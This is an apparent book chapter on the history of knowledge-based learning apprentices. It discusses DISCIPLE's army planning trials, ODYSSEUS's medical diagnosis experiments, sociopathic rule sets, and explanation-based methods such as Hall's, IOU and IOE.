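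In "Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence", the students were the teachers:

| Year | What students taught their agents | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | to identify candidates | past wars between states |
| 2002 | to identify candidates and eliminate some of them | past wars and a hypothetical one |
| 2003 | to test candidates' capabilities and vulnerabilities | past, current and hypothetical conflicts, some involving non-state groups |

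Over the three years, 38 officers attended. On the questionnaire, 10 strongly agreed that a subject-matter expert could use DISCIPLE to build an agent "with limited assistance from a knowledge engineer", 20 agreed, seven were neutral and one disagreed. Their opinions are some evidence because they had taught an agent themselves, but the answers don't measure how much help they had needed or how good their agents were.

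### Merging the work of five teams

The 2003 course included a more demanding experiment. The agent started with 432 concepts and features, 29 tasks and 18 rules, which let it identify leaders as candidate centres of gravity but not test them. The developers and the 13 students first worked together through the case of whether Saddam Hussein was Iraq's centre of gravity in 2003, and from this they added 37 concepts and features to the ontology.

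The students then split into five teams, and each team taught a copy of the agent to test one or two of a leader's capabilities. One team, for instance, covered staying informed and being irreplaceable. The teams used the 2003 Iraq war, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the war on terror as examples. They spent an average of 5 hours 28 minutes and produced about 3.5 rules an hour.

This is less than half the rate at Fort Leavenworth, although each team had two or three people. The comparison is rough because the students worked on a different problem with a different version of the program. Their time also included describing the scenarios and working out the reasoning, while the officers in 1999 had received the reasoning in advance. This suggests that putting the expert's reasoning into words takes much of the time, and that DISCIPLE mainly speeds up the work that follows.

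A knowledge engineer merged the five knowledge bases, which together contributed 99 new rules. The engineer deleted four, refined 12 and left 83 unchanged. Most of the changes removed duplication or narrowed rules that were too general. The high share of unchanged rules is encouraging, but dividing the work by capability gave the teams few chances to contradict one another.

The merged agent then analysed a new scenario, North Korea in 2003. Each team judged the agent only on the capabilities that team had taught. The teams accepted 98.15% of the reasoning steps.

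Unlike the 1999 experiment, this one tested the agent on a case it had not learned from. However, the teams graded their own work and judged only the steps the agent took, so omissions would not have lowered the score. The figure is also for single steps. If errors were independent, a chain of ten steps would be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.9815¹⁰).

Tecuci writes that knowledge engineers still had to make sure the ontology was fairly complete and correct, and develop a general model of how experts break down this kind of problem. Experts found it difficult to express their reasoning even with that model and in ordinary English. DISCIPLE made rules much easier to write, but preparing the ontology and the model remained the bottleneck in knowledge acquisition.

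### Did the agents reason like their teachers?

DISCIPLE appealed to people partly because an agent might learn from a particular person. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that experts saw value in an aid that understood how a particular officer might react, but none of the trials measured this.

At Fort Leavenworth, the officers taught reasoning that the group had supplied. At the War College, the students supplied more of the reasoning themselves, but they worked in teams and within a knowledge engineer's general model. They then judged whether the agent's steps were correct, and an expert can accept a step as correct but be unlikely to take it. In a better test, each officer would critique a new plan before seeing any agent's answer. Researchers would then compare that critique with those of the officer's own agent and the agents taught by the other officers.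 If an agent had captured something personal to its teacher, its critique should match that teacher's best.

The 1999 training already included part of this. According to another slide from the Learning Agents Center, the officers and DISCIPLE each criticized a plan, and the group discussed the results. Repeating the exercise after the teaching, with a new plan and each officer's own agent, would have been a start.

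The comparison would be particularly interesting for centres of gravity, because experts disagree about what the term means. Fowler (2002), an officer studying at the War College, found in *Center of Gravity* that US military manuals contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. A Navy manual, for example, gave a long supply line as a possible centre of gravity. Fowler considered this a mistake, because a supply line is a weak point through which to attack the real centre of gravity, the army it supplies. An agent taught by someone who accepted the Navy's definition could match its teacher's judgments and still be wrong by Fowler's standard.

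Fowler's account of DISCIPLE-COG is favourable and comes from someone close to the project, since Fowler's adviser, Jerry Comello, co-wrote *Development and Deployment of a Disciple Agent for Center of Gravity Analysis* (2002). Even so, Fowler thought the program could help planners list candidates and narrow them to two or three, after which "expert opinion, experience, and intuition" would settle the choice. Tecuci's report likewise leaves to future work the problem of learning why an expert prefers one way of performing a task to another. LEAP had the same difficulty with designers' preferences.

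### From military plans to evidence

The group's later programs deal mostly with weighing evidence. The Learning Agents Center lists papers from 2007 on Disciple-LTA, an assistant for intelligence analysts, followed by papers on TIACRITIS and Cogent. In 2018, the group reported on Co-Arg, which combined Cogent with contributions from a crowd. In 2020, it published a report on a system for intelligence analysis and its evaluation. Since 2015, the group has also worked on agents that help detect and investigate advanced persistent threats, which are long-running, stealthy cyberattacks.

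Several of these systems also teach their users. The idea goes back at least to *Teaching an Agent to Test Students* (Tecuci and Keeling, 1998), in which an educator taught DISCIPLE to write test questions with hints and explanations. A later program, sInvestigator, helps students practise scientific reasoning. According to the Learning Agents Center, about 20 university staff and graduate students attended a workshop on it in 2017.

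The newest entries in the group's list date from 2024 and include a paper by An, Huang and Garner on working with physicians to develop arguments from medical evidence.

The US Army has meanwhile returned to courses of action with a different kind of program. In 2026, its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* described COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer), an experimental tool intended to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. Models of this type learn from large collections of text, without an officer having to teach them step by step.

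## How ODYSSEUS learned from a physician's questions it could not explain

ODYSSEUS, an apprentice for medical diagnosis, learned when it could not explain what a physician had done, whereas LEAP learned from a designer's circuit when it could prove that the circuit worked. ODYSSEUS followed the physician's questions about a patient and looked for a reason behind each one. When it found none, it assumed that its medical knowledge lacked a fact, searched for one that would make the question reasonable, and tested that fact on the records of past patients.

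ODYSSEUS reversed LEAP's approach because nobody could write a theory of disease as strong as LEAP's theory of circuits. It relied instead on an account of how a good diagnostician proceeds, and used that account to find gaps in the medical facts. David Wilkins developed the program at Stanford in the mid-1980s. His thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems*, presents this use of general strategy to learn the facts of a particular field as its main accomplishment.

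### A strategy with no medicine in it

The strategy came out of a project on teaching. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) recounts an attempt to tutor medical students with MYCIN's rules. In one session, a student suggested that a 34-year-old patient might be infected with *Neisseria*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, citing the patient's age. The tutor, GUIDON, replied that age was not evidence for this. MYCIN did have a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55, but it had not yet checked the rule's other conditions. It had therefore drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON marked a sensible answer as wrong.

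MYCIN's rules mixed medical facts with decisions about when to use them. One rule suggests a certain organism if the patient has bacterial meningitis, is at least 17 and is an alcoholic. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that the age condition only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic and has nothing to do with the organism.

NEOMYCIN, built to replace MYCIN for teaching, kept medical knowledge separate from diagnostic strategy. The medical knowledge included facts such as "a stiff neck and a headache suggest meningitis" and a tree of diseases. The strategy consisted of metarules, which are general rules that refer to medical knowledge without containing any. Under one metarule, if two diseases under consideration develop differently, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules, grouped into 29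 tasks such as testing a hypothesis.

Clancey and Letsinger illustrate the metarules with the case of a four-year-old boy with double vision. NEOMYCIN classified double vision as an abnormal neurological sign, so it considered meningitis and then asked how many days the boy had had such signs. The answer was 13, which was slight evidence for chronic meningitis and against the acute form.

Since the metarules contain no medical facts, they can work with knowledge from other fields. Clancey's group turned NEOMYCIN into HERACLES, a shell (an expert system without its domain facts), and used it to build a program that diagnosed faults in metal castings. MINERVA, a later shell, also kept strategy separate from facts. This separation is attractive for an apprentice because somebody can write the strategy once and then use it to collect facts in many fields.

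### The missing fact in the headache case

NEOMYCIN uses metarules to decide what to ask. ODYSSEUS starts from a question the physician has already asked and looks for a chain of metarules that leads to it from a diagnostic goal. The main example is a patient with a headache. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. The patient complains of a headache, and the physician asks about visual problems.
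2. ODYSSEUS looks for metarules that could lead to this question. One of them is: "If the patient has finding F, and G is a follow-up question for F, ask about G."
3. It fills in the variables, with the headache as F and visual problems as G. The patient does have a headache, but the medical knowledge does not list visual problems as a follow-up question for headaches, so the chain breaks.
4. It tries the other chains, and they all break too. This is an explanation failure, meaning that the program finds no explanation for an expert's action.
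5. It returns to the broken chains and looks for one that a single new fact would complete. The chain in step 3 needs only the fact that visual problems are a follow-up question for headaches.
6. It tests this fact against past patients, then keeps or discards it.

Step 5, metarule chain completion, lets the program learn facts that do not follow from those it already has, much as Mahadevan's determinations do in LEAP.

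Other facts might also complete a chain. Suppose the physician is already considering migraine, tension headache and a brain tumour:

| Why the physician might ask about visual problems | Fact that would complete the chain |
|---|---|
| To follow up the headache | Visual problems are a follow-up question for headaches |
| To test for migraine | Visual problems are evidence for migraine |
| To test for a brain tumour | Visual problems are evidence for a brain tumour |
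| To separate migraine from tension headache | The two differ in how they affect vision |

Each of these repairs adds one fact because ODYSSEUS relied on a single-fault assumption, that each failed explanation lacks only one fact. Without this assumption, the search grows very quickly. If there were 19 kinds of fact, each linking two items from a list of 200 findings and diseases, there would be 19 × 200 × 200 = 760,000 possible facts, but nearly 300 billion possible pairs of facts.

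If only one fact is missing from the chain, the metarule, the patient and the question determine almost everything else, which greatly narrows down what the missing fact could be. They determine much less when two facts are missing. For example, the physician may be thinking of a disease X that causes headaches and affects vision. If the program lacks both facts, X could be almost any disease in its knowledge base, or one it does not contain.

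The assumption is therefore most reasonable when the knowledge base is nearly complete. In a sparse one, the program may find no repair, or it may find a wrong repair that adds one fact when the right repair needs two.

### Testing a new fact on past patients

ODYSSEUS tested its candidates with confirmation procedures, which use a library of solved cases to judge a proposed fact. Each kind of fact needs its own procedure, because a finding can be good evidence for a disease without being worth asking about as a follow-up, for instance if it is rare or expensive to check. The knowledge base had 19 kinds of fact, and the group built procedures for three of them. For the other 16, ODYSSEUS had no automatic way to judge a repair, even if it could work out what the repair should be.

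Evidence for a disease is a natural kind of fact to test, because the program can count patients. Wilkins and Ma (1989), in *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, explain how to calculate the strength of such a rule. Their example states that if a patient has had surgery and has a gram-negative infection, the organism may be *Klebsiella*. They had 104 cases:

| | Met the rule's conditions | Did not | Total |
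|---|---|---|---|
| *Klebsiella* | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| No *Klebsiella* | 8 | 73 | 81 |

Of the 18 patients who met the conditions, 10 had *Klebsiella*. This is a share of q = 10/18, or about 56%, compared with p = 23/104, or about 22%, of all the patients. When q is larger than p, the strength of the rule is

(q − p) / (q × (1 − p)) = (0.556 − 0.221) / (0.556 × 0.779) = 0.77.

The strength is 0 if the conditions make no difference and 1 if everyone who meets them has the disease. The part of ODYSSEUS that formed rules from cases also required each rule to apply to a large enough share of the cases and separate them well enough. A rule could not have too many conditions or classify the cases in nearly the same way as another rule.

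These requirements guard against coincidences, but they make it hard to learn about rare diseases. The library that Wilkins and Ma used for their main experiment had 112 cases, including seven patients with a brain abscess and four with tuberculous meningitis. With so few patients, a statistical test could easily reject a true claim about either disease and could accept a false one by chance.

The test also does not establish why the physician asked the question. Suppose the physician asked about visual problems because of a possible tumour, but ODYSSEUS proposed that visual problems are evidence for migraine. If the records support this, the program keeps it as a fact, which may be true and improve later diagnoses even though it was not the physician's reason. DISCIPLE would have asked its expert about the proposed reason, whereas ODYSSEUS checked it against the records, which contain diagnoses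 and findings but not the physician's reasoning.

Even if ODYSSEUS recovers the right link, it does not learn the biology behind it. Clancey distinguishes a medical rule from its "support", the justification for believing it. MYCIN ruled out the antibiotic tetracycline for children under seven. The support is that the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can discolour the teeth. A physician who knows this may still prescribe tetracycline if it is the only drug that could save a child's life. A program that has only the rule cannot recognize when to break it. The metarules refer to links between findings and diseases, so completing a chain can supply a missing link but not its support.

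### Ten reasons for one question

For most questions, ODYSSEUS found too many explanations rather than none, so it ranked them. In 1985, the group reported about ten possible justifications for a typical action and as many as a hundred for some.

Clancey reproduces one of its analyses. A student diagnosing a patient asks about seizures, which could point to several conditions, including meningitis, bleeding around the brain, and a mass such as a tumour inside the skull. ODYSSEUS works upwards from the question to list every justification it can find, then works downwards from an overall plan for the diagnosis to compare the two. It concludes that the student is probably testing for meningitis as part of distinguishing between several possible diseases. Three interpretations still fit the student's other question, about fever.

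The surrounding questions help identify the reason for a question because people usually pursue one idea for a while. If each of three questions has ten possible justifications, there are 1,000 combinations, but a student following a single line of thought would produce only a few of them. The method has difficulty when a physician changes direction, because the most coherent combination is then wrong.

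The order of the questions may also be informative. Donoho and Wilkins (1994), in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-Solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement*, describe a later apprentice, SKIPPER, that used the order to find and repair gaps in a knowledge base about hearing disorders. If an expert always asks the most informative question first, asking about dizziness before earache suggests that the question about dizziness is more informative. But the expert may have asked about dizziness first out of habit, or because the patient looked unsteady. Donoho and Wilkins therefore examined which assumptions about the expert their method needed and how much these mattered.

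Having many justifications also makes gaps harder to notice. Suppose a physician asks about seizures because the patient may have stopped taking a sedative, and the program's medical knowledge contains nothing about withdrawal. ODYSSEUS finds that seizures are relevant to meningitis, accepts that explanation, and learns nothing. It detects the missing fact only if every other justification fails. As its knowledge grows, it can explain more questions, so it is more likely to explain one wrongly and miss the gap. This is a serious weakness in a program that learns only from failures. Ranking the justifications does not remove it, because the correct one is not among them.

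Clancey describes a good way to measure such errors. The group made "synthetic students" by deliberately changing NEOMYCIN's knowledge, had each altered version diagnose patients, and compared ODYSSEUS's interpretation with the changes they had made. This method gave them a record of the real reasons for each question, which they could not get from a physician. Clancey wrote that the evaluation was still in progress, and its results would show how well ODYSSEUS interprets a program that follows its own metarules, which is easier than interpreting a person who may not follow them.

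ODYSSEUS served two purposes because the group was interested in students. When a question makes sense only with a fact that the knowledge base lacks, a tutor can treat this as a possible misconception if a student asked it, and an apprentice can treat it as something to learn if an experienced physician did. The program has to assume in advance whether the person asking is right, because the questions look the same. Wilkins's thesis describes ODYSSEUS as the first demonstration of one technique for transferring expertise both into and out of an expert system.

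### The experiment on 112 cases

The main test used the 112 solved cases from patient records at Stanford. The program had to choose among ten diseases, including several kinds of meningitis and headache.

| Knowledge base | Correct diagnoses | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32 | 29% |
| After automatic correction of existing rules | 62 | 55% |
| After correction, then learning from two cases | 68 | 61% |
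| After correction, then watching a physician solve two cases | 73 | 65% |

The starting score was poor. The most common disease in the library was bleeding around the brain, and a program that always gave this diagnosis would have been right for 21 patients.

Between the first row and the last, the program's correct diagnoses rose from 32 to 73. It gained 30 of those 41 diagnoses before it had watched anyone, by repairing rules it already had. The experiment is therefore better evidence for automatic rule correction than for apprenticeship, and it would be misleading to attribute the whole rise to watching a physician.

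Watching added 11 correct diagnoses, still a large gain from two patients. A physician's questions reveal what seemed relevant at each point, whereas a finished case gives only the findings and the answer. This could explain why watching did better than learning from two finished cases, by 73 correct diagnoses to 68. But even if the two methods differed on only five cases, one method or the other would win all five by chance one time in 16. The result may also depend heavily on which two cases the physician solved. Repeating the experiment with other pairs of cases and other physicians would show whether the advantage is real.

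Wilkins and Ma give a breakdown by disease for the version that scored 73:

| Disease | Patients | Correct | Wrongly diagnosed in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Viral meningitis | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Bleeding around the brain | 21 | 16 | 3 |
| Primary brain tumour | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Brain abscess | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The other five diseases | 41 | 29 | 4 |

In seven more cases, the program reached no diagnosis. It recognized nearly every patient with bacterial or viral meningitis, but in 25 of its 39 errors it gave one of these diagnoses to a patient who had something else. This fits the program's history, since MYCIN had extensive rules about meningitis and little knowledge of the diseases that resemble it. The errors also suggest that the knowledge base still had large gaps about tumours and abscesses, where the single-fault assumption is least reliable.

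The scores probably overstate how well the program would have done on new patients. ODYSSEUS tested proposed facts on solved cases, and Wilkins and Ma also used solved cases to calculate the strengths of rules. If the same library is used for these steps and for the final score, the program will tend to keep rules that happen to suit those 112 patients. This problem affects both the gain from correcting rules and the gain from watching the physician. The usual remedy is to set some cases aside for the final test. In August 1989, Wilkins and Ma described dividing the library into 70% for training and 30% for validation as part of their ongoing experiments, so they had not yet reported results from that split.

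### Good rules that do harm together

A confirmation procedure tests one fact at a time. Wilkins and Ma show that this is not enough, because rules that are each good can perform badly together. They call a knowledge base of individually good rules "sociopathic" if removing some of them would make it more accurate, however much computing time is available.

For example, suppose a patient with viral meningitis has a stiff neck and finds bright light painful. One rule gives bacterial meningitis 0.4 for the stiff neck, another gives it 0.4 for the sensitivity to light, and a third gives viral meningitis 0.6 for the mild course of the illness. If the program adds the scores, bacterial meningitis wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Each rule may be accurate on average, but the first two reflect the same inflammation, so adding their scores counts it twice. If either were removed, the program would reach the right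 diagnosis.

Making a faulty rule more specific, the obvious fix, can make matters worse. In the *Klebsiella* rule, Wilkins and Ma consider replacing "surgery" with "neurosurgery". The new rule is wrong for two patients instead of eight, but its strength rises from 0.77 to 0.92, so other rules are less able to outweigh it when it is wrong. The group had originally corrected one misdiagnosis at a time, as TEIRESIAS did, and found that fixing one patient's diagnosis often led to a wrong one for another.

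Wilkins and Ma therefore looked for the best subset of the existing rules. About 370 rules have 2³⁷⁰ subsets, a number with 112 digits. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds the best subset. Their program looks for a good subset instead. It finds the misdiagnosed cases, ranks the rules that contributed to the errors, deletes a few of the worst and runs all the cases again. When deletions no longer help, it undoes the last one and stops.

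After eight rounds, the program had removed 21 rules, and the number of correct diagnoses had risen from 73 to 80. Removing these rules helped about two-thirds as much as watching the physician had. Correct diagnoses of brain tumours rose from three to ten, while gains and losses among the other diagnoses cancelled out.

One of the losses was in bacterial meningitis, which the program now missed in four patients instead of two, though it wrongly diagnosed the disease in only four instead of 13. Wilkins and Ma observe that missing a disease is often more harmful than a false alarm, because a physician can catch a false alarm with further tests, while a patient with a missed disease may go home. Yet the settings in their experiment weighed a rule's part in a false alarm ten times as heavily as its part in a missed diagnosis. These settings were adjustable, and a hospital would probably have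 wanted to reverse them. The total of 80 counts every error equally, so it does not show this trade-off.

A true fact that ODYSSEUS learned from a good question could still lower its overall score because, unlike one of LEAP's implementation rules, a new medical fact changes the balance of evidence for every patient it applies to. This problem affects any apprentice that learns uncertain rules one at a time.

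### When the strategy is incomplete

ODYSSEUS attributes every explanation failure to a fault in its medical knowledge, which makes sense only if its metarules cover every reason a physician might have for asking a question. A physician may ask about a patient's job to put the patient at ease, or repeat an earlier question to check whether the patient's memory is reliable. If no metarule covers such purposes, ODYSSEUS will look for a medical fact to explain the question instead. It may conclude that the job is evidence for some disease, and the data in a small case library may support that conclusion by chance.

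Clancey gives some reasons to think the strategy could become nearly complete. There are far fewer metarules than medical facts, so researchers might be able to explore them exhaustively. The same procedure could also diagnose faults in castings, which suggests that it captures something general.

The origin of the metarules is less reassuring, because the group based them largely on the teaching of one physician, Tim Beckett, who was unusually good at stating general principles. They checked the result against the reasoning of Beckett's best student, who had learned from him. Clancey presents this as proof that at least one such procedure exists, and does not claim that all physicians follow it. He also reports that writing a new metarule usually meant defining a new kind of relation between findings, diseases or rules. If a metarule is missing, the relation it needs may be missing too,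 and in that case ODYSSEUS cannot express what it needs to learn.

A physician with a different method could therefore mislead the program more than a less skilled one who reasoned as Beckett did. Comparing the program's failures across several physicians might help distinguish gaps in its medical knowledge from differences in strategy. A missing fact should cause failures whenever it is relevant, whichever physician is asking. If one physician's questions cause failures across many unrelated diseases, a difference in strategy is the more likely cause.

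### When the physician is wrong

ODYSSEUS learned from individual questions, and its design also assumed that a good line of questioning could be instructive even if the physician's final diagnosis was wrong. For example, asking a patient with a headache about visual problems is reasonable even if the physician later mistakes a tumour for a migraine. An apprentice that learned only from successful cases would discard many good questions, and it would have to wait until somebody knew the correct diagnosis.

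The assumption is weaker if the physician's question comes from a false belief. For example, a physician might wrongly believe that a certain rash is typical of viral meningitis and ask about it. ODYSSEUS, unable to explain the question, would propose that belief as the missing fact. It would have reconstructed the physician's reasoning correctly, but the fact would be false. A confirmation procedure could reject it by counting how many patients with viral meningitis had the rash, if the records mention rashes and this is one of the three kinds of fact the program can test.

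In this case, capturing what the expert had in mind and improving the knowledge base are different goals. A tutoring program would keep the mistaken belief as a record of how the person reasons, so that it could correct the misunderstanding, but an apprentice meant to diagnose patients should discard the belief.

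## What apprentices did when an explanation was missing or wrong

ODYSSEUS treated every failed explanation as a sign of a missing medical fact, but a domain theory can let a program down in other ways. Danyluk (1989), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*, separates theories that are incomplete, intractable and incorrect. A program that has to explain a designer's circuit can meet all three problems:

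- The theory lacks a fact. Without the law of double negation, for example, LEAP could not have proved that its three NOR gates were correct.
- A proof exists, but finding it takes too long. This is likely for a large circuit that the designer drew in one step.
- The program finds a proof, but part of the theory is false, and the circuit does not work.

A program usually cannot determine whether a fact is missing or the search is too long, because it finds no explanation in either case. A false explanation is harder to catch because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

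### Rejecting what the program cannot prove

LEAP formed a rule from a circuit only after proving the circuit correct, which kept designers' mistakes out of the rules. If the Rutgers students had used LEAP, a circuit with an OR gate in place of a NOR would have failed the proof, and LEAP would not have formed a rule from it.

The same policy discards sound techniques that the theory does not cover. One of these delays a bit by a clock cycle, using two inverters and two pass gates, which are transistors that work as switches. The first switch closes, lets the bit through to an inverter, and opens again. The bit stays at the inverter's input as electric charge because the wire and the transistor have some capacitance, or ability to hold charge. The second switch then passes the inverted bit to the other inverter, which restores its original value. In NMOS, the whole circuit takes six transistors.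 Under a theory that omits capacitance, an open switch leaves the inverter without an input. A program with that theory cannot prove that the bit survives, so it has to reject the circuit.

Leaving out capacitance also lets faulty circuits pass verification. Much of the capacitance on a chip is parasitic, an unwanted result of the layout. A long wire has to charge before its voltage changes, so signals arrive late. Suppose that a and b are both steady from 0 to 4 nanoseconds and feed a NOR gate that needs both to be steady at the same time for 3 nanoseconds. According to the theory, they overlap for 4 nanoseconds, so the proof succeeds. But if b travels along a long wire and arrives 2 nanoseconds late, it is steady from 2 to 6, and the overlap at the gate is only 2 nanoseconds. The circuit then fails on the chip, and a stricter proof would not have helped, because every step of this one is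 valid.

### Learning from the part left over

Rejecting a whole circuit also wastes the parts the program understood. *Learning by Failing to Explain* (Hall, 1988) points out that a student who can identify the baffling step in a proof is better off than one who is baffled by all of it. Hall's program explained as much of a circuit as it could and learned from the part it could not explain.

One of Hall's examples is an adder that follows a known design except for one exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The details here are invented. The program knows how to build a two-bit adder, and for each bit it uses

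sum = c XOR (a XOR b)

carry = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

where c is the carry from the previous bit. The designer's adder is the same, except that in the second bit four NAND gates compute a XOR b. The program has no rule for this.

1. The program starts from the specification, "two-bit adder", and expands it with its own rules into XOR, AND and OR gates.
2. It compares this circuit with the designer's, working inwards from the inputs. Two points match if they are the same function of points that already match. This accounts for the first bit and all the carries.
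3. It works inwards from the outputs. In both circuits, an XOR gate produces the second sum bit, and one input of that gate is a carry that already matches. The other inputs must therefore correspond too.
4. It removes everything that matches. This leaves a XOR b in one circuit and the four NAND gates in the other.
5. It conjectures a new rule, that four NAND gates connected in this way can implement XOR.

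The program assumes that the designer's adder works and infers from the NAND gates' position that they compute XOR, without proving it. An override in VEXED would supply the specification and circuit that the method needs.

The method works poorly when the unfamiliar parts are at the edges. If a designer puts unfamiliar buffers on the inputs and outputs of a familiar adder, the matching cannot get past them, and the program conjectures a single rule about as large as the whole circuit. Danyluk also criticized an earlier version for assuming that only one rule was missing and for needing examples a teacher had tailored to the failure.

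The 1988 program could partly repair oversized rules. Whenever it learned something new, it went back to its old conjectures and tried to explain them. For example, if an old rule combined an unfamiliar buffer with an unfamiliar gate, and the program later learned about the buffer from another circuit, it could reduce the rule to one about the gate alone. Hall thought this would suit learning apprentices, because people enter examples slowly, which leaves the computer with spare time.

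### How far the program had to search

Hall's program searched every allowed sequence of rule applications up to a fixed number of steps, called the search depth. With a depth of 2, it failed to explain a small circuit and conjectured that NOT (p NOR q) can implement p OR q. This is true, but the program could already have derived it in three steps by rewriting the NOR as NOT (p OR q), recognizing the double negation and removing it. With a depth of 3, it explained the whole circuit using rules it already had.

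A deeper search can stall. In another test, the program had to explain why a XOR "false" equals a, with a search depth of 8. Some of its rules, such as those for expanding the constant "false" into a larger circuit, applied almost everywhere. Hall stopped the run after two hours, by which point the program had examined over 200 nodes (partly transformed circuits) without making progress. After Hall barred it from using some of the rules in one direction, it needed only 42 nodes. The improvement depended on a person knowing which rules were causing trouble.

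Simpler lessons also helped. The program could not explain a circuit that adds one to a two-bit number when its search was limited to depth 6. Hall calculated that a search to depth 8 would be enough, but would cover more than 10,000 nodes and take over 12 hours. After the program studied four easier circuits and stored each result as a one-step rule, it explained the original circuit at depth 6 with 19 nodes. That number leaves out the searches done during the lessons, one of which took 123 nodes. Somebody also had to choose the lessons, and an expert at work does not solve problems in an order that suits the program.

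After these lessons, the program could also learn from a version of the circuit whose carry came out one clock cycle late. It isolated the delay and conjectured a rule for building a delay from two pass gates and two inverters. It acquired a technique that a program with no theory of capacitance would have to reject, but it did not learn why the technique works. The charge leaks away after a while, so the clock must not run too slowly, but the conjectured rule omits this condition.

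Hall's program could not check whether applying a rule preserved a circuit's function, so it asked a person each time. Hall argued that its conjectures were never "incorrect", because each one held in at least the circuit it came from and would be checked before every later use. But some were useless because they applied only in very unusual surroundings. The argument also depends on a competent checker. If LEAP's verifier checked the conjectures using a theory that omitted capacitance, it would block the delay rule every time.

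Hall ran about 20 tests of the main algorithm on prepared circuits, with no data from working experts, and did not measure how often useless rules appeared. The tests are good evidence that a program can isolate an unfamiliar technique, but they don't show how often it would do so in a design office.

### Looking for patterns the theory does not explain

A theory may also explain an example and still miss part of what the expert means. *Induction over the unexplained*, or IOU, deals with concepts that have a practical part, which the theory covers, and a conventional part, which it does not. *Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) illustrates this with cups. The theory defines a drinking vessel as something stable, light and graspable with an upward-pointing hollow, but that definition also fits mugs and shot glasses. The program receives two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can.

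1. The can has no handle and does not insulate, so it is not graspable under the theory. The program discards it, because the theory already excludes it.
2. The program deletes every feature that the theory uses. Only colour, volume and shape remain.
3. It gives the remaining descriptions to a similarity-based learner, which finds that both cups have a small volume, while the shot glass is tiny and the mug is large.
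4. It combines the two parts, so a cup is a drinking vessel with a small volume.

Without the theory, the same learner concluded from the five objects that a cup is anything red, or anything white with a handle.

In a test on soybean diseases, IOU was about as accurate after 100 examples as the similarity-based learner was after 200. However, IOU's theory came from the data rather than from an expert. Mooney generated rules from all the cases, including those later used for testing, and then made the rules too general by deleting 20% of the features. Mooney recognized that this could give IOU indirect information about the test cases, and added an experiment with an independent theory.

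IOU also assumes that the explained and unexplained parts of a concept involve different features. Circuit designers working with LEAP could easily have broken this assumption. A circuit's function determines whether a design is correct, but it also affects whether three NOR gates are the cheapest option. IOU would delete the function because the theory of correctness uses it, then search the remaining features for the designer's preference.

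### Looking for patterns inside the explanations

Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, kept the explained features and compared the explanations. They called this *induction over explanations* (IOE) and tested it on chess. In a knight fork, a knight attacks the king and another piece at once, so the king has to move and the knight takes the other piece.

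The theory contained the rules of chess and a definition of an idea broader than a fork, a check that leads to the loss of material. When a program explains one fork and generalizes the proof, it gets a rule that also covers positions where one piece gives check and a different piece makes the capture, because nothing in the rules of chess, and so nothing in the proof, requires the same piece to do both.

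IOE explains several forks and lines up the matching entries:

| Entry in the explanation | First fork | Second fork | What IOE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of piece giving check | knight | knight | knight |
| Square it checks from | e3 | c7 | any square |
| Square the capturing piece starts from | e3 | c7 | the same square as above |
| Piece captured | bishop | rook | any piece |

IOE keeps "knight" because it is the same in every example. The squares vary between examples, but the two entries are equal within each fork, so IOE requires the same piece to fill both roles.

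IOE learned all five chess concepts in the study, and the other explanation-based methods learned at most one. It succeeded with two differently written theories of chess, one written by someone else for another purpose, so the result does not depend on a theory designed to suit the method. Two well-chosen examples are enough for it to learn the concept of a knight fork. Eight random examples gave a 99% chance of an exactly correct definition.

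IOE could have helped LEAP, whose rule for F AND G was too broad because it had dropped the ORs in the designer's example. If the designer used the NOR design several times, always with ORs, IOE would put the ORs back.

It would do the same with a coincidence. In the chess study, only about a tenth of the forks against a king used a knight, so IOE needed about 35 examples for a 99% chance of learning that any type of piece could make such a fork. An expert who always works on one product may never provide the example that would remove a false condition.

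### Tracing a failure to a false belief

When a false explanation has already produced a rule, the program has to find the error in the explanation. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, proposed recording the beliefs behind the program's knowledge. They were working on an apprentice for interpreting well logs, which are measurements taken down a borehole. Geology rarely allows proofs like LEAP's, so a justification may have to rest on approximations. When a conclusion was wrong, the program could use the record to list the supporting beliefs that might be at fault.

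For the NOR gate with the long wire, the record might include the assumption "signals travel along wires without delay". When the chip failed, this would be listed as a possible cause, and a designer could restrict the rule to short wires. This works only if somebody wrote the assumption down. People usually leave out wire delays because they have not thought about them, and then the record contains no such assumption to check. Smith and colleagues built a simple implementation to show that the idea was feasible, but it does not show that the method could find the faulty assumption in a large knowledge base.

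A program can also deal with errors without diagnosing them. Danyluk describes LP, an equation solver by Silver that kept a score for each method it had learned. The score rose when the method solved an equation and fell when it did not, until LP stopped using the bad ones. This approach takes little effort and works when the theory is mostly right. It would suit chip design less well, because a bad rule might ruin several chips before its score fell far enough.

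### Choosing a response from the conversation

Each of these programs had a single response or tried several in a fixed order. Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, argue that the right response depends on what the teacher has just said. Their program, Instructo-Soar, controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, a light and some buttons. It took instructions in simple English and tried to explain each one by simulating the action and checking whether it led to the goal. When it did not, the program could respond in four ways.

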